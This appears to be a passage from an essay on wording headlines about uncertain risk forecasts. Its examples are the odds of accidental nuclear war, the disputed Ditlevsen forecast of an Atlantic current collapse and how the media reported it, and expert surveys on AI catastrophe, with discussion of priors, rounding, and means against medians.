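Even when there is good evidence that the danger builds up, as with some earthquakes, a probability such as "30% chance of a great earthquake off Nemuro within ten years" is more informative than "overdue".

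"As high as" and "up to" have the same fault as "as early as". They give one end of a range without its probability.

### Four headlines from 81 quiet years

The 81 years without an accidental nuclear war could produce four very different headlines.

| Headline | Is it true? | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Average wait for accidental nuclear war is infinite" | Yes, under both standard priors | It will never happen |
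| "Accidental nuclear war more likely than not by 2107" | Only under the uniform prior; the Jeffreys prior gives 2269 | It will happen around 2107, and the next few decades are safe |
| "Chance of accidental nuclear war by 2036 is 6% to 11%" | Yes, if one of the two priors is reasonable | It is unlikely but worth preparing for |
| "Accidental nuclear war five times as likely as a road crash to kill you" | Only as an average, if the war kills 10% of humanity and the road risk is close to America's | Researchers have shown that war is the greater danger |

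The first headline is the most misleading, although its arithmetic is correct. The second leaves out a 20% chance of war within 20 years, and the fourth leaves out a one in three chance that the roads are more dangerous.

The ten-year chance is the best of the four, but a reader could think that 6% to 11% covers all the uncertainty. Each figure is already an average over many plausible rates. If we somehow learned the true rate, the ten-year chance could turn out to be anywhere from 0.02% to 21% under the Jeffreys prior, or from 0.6% to 31% under the uniform prior. Someone deciding whether to prepare should use the averages, but the first sentence should mention how little evidence they rest on:

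> Estimated chance of accidental nuclear war by 2036: 6% to 11%
>
> The estimate is based only on the 81 years without such a war since 1945, and the true risk could be far lower or several times higher.

### Rounding and very wide ranges

A forecaster should round only at the end. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of accidental war next year is 0.6%. Rounding this to 1% before calculating the chance over a decade gives almost 10% instead of 5.7%. The final figure should rarely have more than two digits, and even "5.7%" looks too precise when another reasonable prior gives 11%.

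Rounding a probability of 0.08% to the nearest whole percent gives zero, so "less than 0.1%" is better. When comparing two small risks, a writer should use the same denominator for both. "1 in 1,000 against 10 in 1,000" is easier to follow than "1 in 1,000 against 1 in 100", where the smaller risk has the bigger denominator.

If a range spans a factor of 100 or more, its midpoint is useless. In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental nuclear war, the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 7%. The midpoint is 3.5%, four times the model's median. An honest headline would be "Yearly risk of accidental nuclear war could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 14", followed by a sentence explaining that these are the ends of a 90% range.

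When even the top of the range is low, the headline can give only the top. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance that a solar storm will kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade at between 0.00066% and 0.71%. The top of that range is about 1,000 times the bottom. Nearly all of the spread comes from their estimate of the chance that a very large storm would kill that many people, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Multiplying their stated inputs gives a slightly wider range, 0.0004% to 1.1%. "Chance of a solar storm killing a million people in the next decade is about 1% at most" would be a fair headline for either range. The next sentence should add that the chance may be far smaller.

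### "As early as 2025"

In July 2023 many news outlets reported that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north, could collapse within two years. A collapse would cool Europe and disrupt the rains that billions of people depend on. The reports relied on *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023). The paper used sea temperatures since 1870 as a substitute for measurements of the AMOC, which began only in 2004. It fitted a model in which the circulation gradually loses stability, and extended the trend to the date when its present state would disappear.

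Their original 95% range for that date was 2025 to 2095. Read as a forecast, this gave about a 1 in 40 chance of collapse by 2025. The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, turned both ends into hard limits, "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095". The Guardian's report, as republished in The Irish Times' *Gulf stream could collapse for first time in 12,000 years* (2023), had "as early as 2025" in the headline and the full range just below it. Other outlets changed the meaning further. Research Career wrote that the current could collapse "by 2025", and Green Matters wrote in *A Gulf Stream Collapse Would Have Devastating Climate Effects* that it could collapse "in 2025".

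Some outlets did better with the same material. Jaynes put the whole range in the headline, *Gulf Stream Could Collapse Between 2025 and 2095, Bringing Disastrous Climate Impacts*. Scientific American reported in the subheading of *Is A Mega Ocean Current About to Shut Down?* that some experts thought the evidence insufficient.

The year 2025 passed without a collapse, which is hardly evidence against a forecast that gave a collapse that year such a small chance. The 2025 date was also partly the result of a programming mistake. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, posted corrected code that moved the best estimate from 2057 to 2065. The journal published their *Author Correction* in August 2025, and the range is now 2037 to 2109. Random fluctuations could make the current collapse before its stable state disappears, so a collapse is possible even before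 2037.

The range also assumes that the model is right. The Ditlevsens simulated 1,000 histories from their fitted model and checked how much the estimated date varied between them. This measures the effect of chance, but not of choosing the wrong model or data. When they adjusted the sea temperatures for global warming in another way, the best estimate moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

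Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method more severely. They applied it to simulated data from a system that cannot tip, and it always produced a date. With a different set of sea temperatures, the predicted tipping date for the Atlantic current moved to the 3000s, and with a different way of inferring the current's strength, it moved beyond 4700. In some versions, almost a quarter of the estimates were infinite. They also found that the temperature fluctuations, whose growth the method treats as a warning sign, grew throughout the record only in the dataset that the Ditlevsens had used. At least part of that growth came from the way the dataset's compilers had filled gaps in the early measurements.

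The Ditlevsens pointed out that their model fits the data well. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that the same model fits data from a different simulated ocean about equally well and still gets the date wrong. This is a strong objection to any headline that gives a year, but it does not show that the current is safe. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, based their conclusion on the movement of fresh water in the Atlantic, not on the disputed statistics.

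The forecast also depends on future emissions, as the Ditlevsens made clear. The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) reports simulations in which the current survived 5.5°C of slow warming but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose faster.

A better headline for the study, using the corrected figures, would be:

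> Disputed forecast: Atlantic current likely to reach tipping point this century if emissions keep rising
>
> Two Danish researchers estimate that the current will reach the point of collapse between 2037 and 2109, but the UN's climate panel considers a collapse before 2100 very unlikely.

In the panel's vocabulary, "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%, so the two sources contradict each other. At a workshop in June 2026, 61 experts discussed the evidence. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that warming will weaken the current, but also that statistical warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose". A headline about the science as a whole should therefore leave out the year: "Warming will weaken Atlantic current, but scientists can't yet date a collapse".

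### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Surveys about AI need even more careful wording, because researchers define "catastrophe" in very different ways. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey defined an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts' average probability of such an outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming no additional safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in deception or weapons design.

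Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* began with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". But the 21.5% is the chance that dangerous capabilities will lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that AI will gain them, and a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it did $100 billion in damage. That financial threshold is much lower than the threshold of a million deaths. At $6 million per death, the value that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, a million deaths are equivalent to $6 trillion, or 60 times the financial threshold. Readers told only about the deaths will imagine a much larger disaster than the definition requires.

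Axios also described its five risks as the most probable, but Saeri and colleagues had ranked them by average severity. The five included false information, which the experts gave a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but not AI systems that pursue unintended goals, which they gave about a 17% chance. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap. The researchers did not ask the experts to estimate that chance.

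The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defined an AI-related catastrophe much more strictly, as one in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The institute asked for probabilities under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the same survey, the institute asked about a far smaller event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. This table compares the two surveys with Samotsvety's forecast for AI.

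| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | None | 62% (median expert) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues | The same | By 2030 | Affordable safeguards | 12% (mean) |
| Samotsvety | More than a million deaths in one year | Ten years | None | 9.7% (geometric mean) |
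| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity dies | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% (median expert) |

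A journalist could describe any of these numbers as the "chance of AI catastrophe", although the highest is nearly 800 times the lowest. IDM's headline, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, gives no probability, so readers have to guess whether "could" means 1% or 50%.

The condition attached to a forecast can matter as much as the definition. The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. A headline that gave only the 10% would present a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. To get an overall probability, a reader also needs to know how likely rapid progress is.

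The method of combining forecasts can also change the result. Samotsvety's six forecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a million people in a single year within the next decade at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The mean is 17% and the median is 13%. Samotsvety published 9.7%, which it got by converting each probability *p* into odds, p/(1 − p), taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting that back into a probability.

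The gap between mean and median can be much larger. Suppose nine forecasters give a catastrophe a 0.5% chance and a tenth gives it 40%. The median is 0.5%, but the mean is 4.5%, nine times as high. Nobody can give a chance below zero, so the nine can do little to offset the tenth. Samotsvety's three estimates for an alien invasion that kills a million people ranged from 0.00000025% to 0.1%, and their mean is more than 300 times their median.

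The *median* describes the typical forecaster. The *mean* is the better estimate for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, but one badly mistaken person can dominate it. Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians, which may explain part of the gap between their results. A headline should say "average" or "typical expert", and the text should show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The 95% interval that Saeri and colleagues give for their highest figure, 17% to 26%, shows only how precisely they measured the average opinion, and individual experts could be far outside it. Disagreement between groups matters too. For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median member of the public gave 35%, compared with 62% for the experts and 70% for people with outstanding forecasting records.

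These headlines would suit the two surveys:

> Experts judge that, without new safeguards, dangerous AI has a 1 in 5 chance of causing catastrophe by 2030
>
> The figure is an average of expert opinions. "Catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society.

> Typical expert sees a 2% to 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100
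>
> The estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

### Does careful wording weaken a warning?

An editor could object that nobody will read such headlines, or that the qualifications will make a real danger sound doubtful. The rewritten headline about the Atlantic current is short enough, at 15 words, one fewer than the version in The Irish Times. But it may attract fewer readers, because "2025" was more alarming than "this century".

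Some evidence suggests that uncertainty discourages action. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. The results suggest that people may cooperate to avoid it only if the uncertainty about its position is no more than 10% to 30% of its value. But leaving the uncertainty out of a headline does not reduce it, and readers will find out about it when the date passes. Even the groups that knew the threshold fairly precisely did not act with full caution, so a precise date would not guarantee action.

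It is also unclear whether frightening people works. *Climate Endgame*, a paper calling for more research on the worst outcomes of climate change, describes the evidence on fearful and hopeful messages as mixed, even across reviews that combine many studies. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of tipping points conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action.

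A journalist can give a careful but strong warning by reporting that a risk is too high, without naming a year. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf told The Guardian in 2023 that a collapse of the Atlantic current was a risk we should rule out with 99.9% certainty. By that standard, even a 1% chance is ten times too high.
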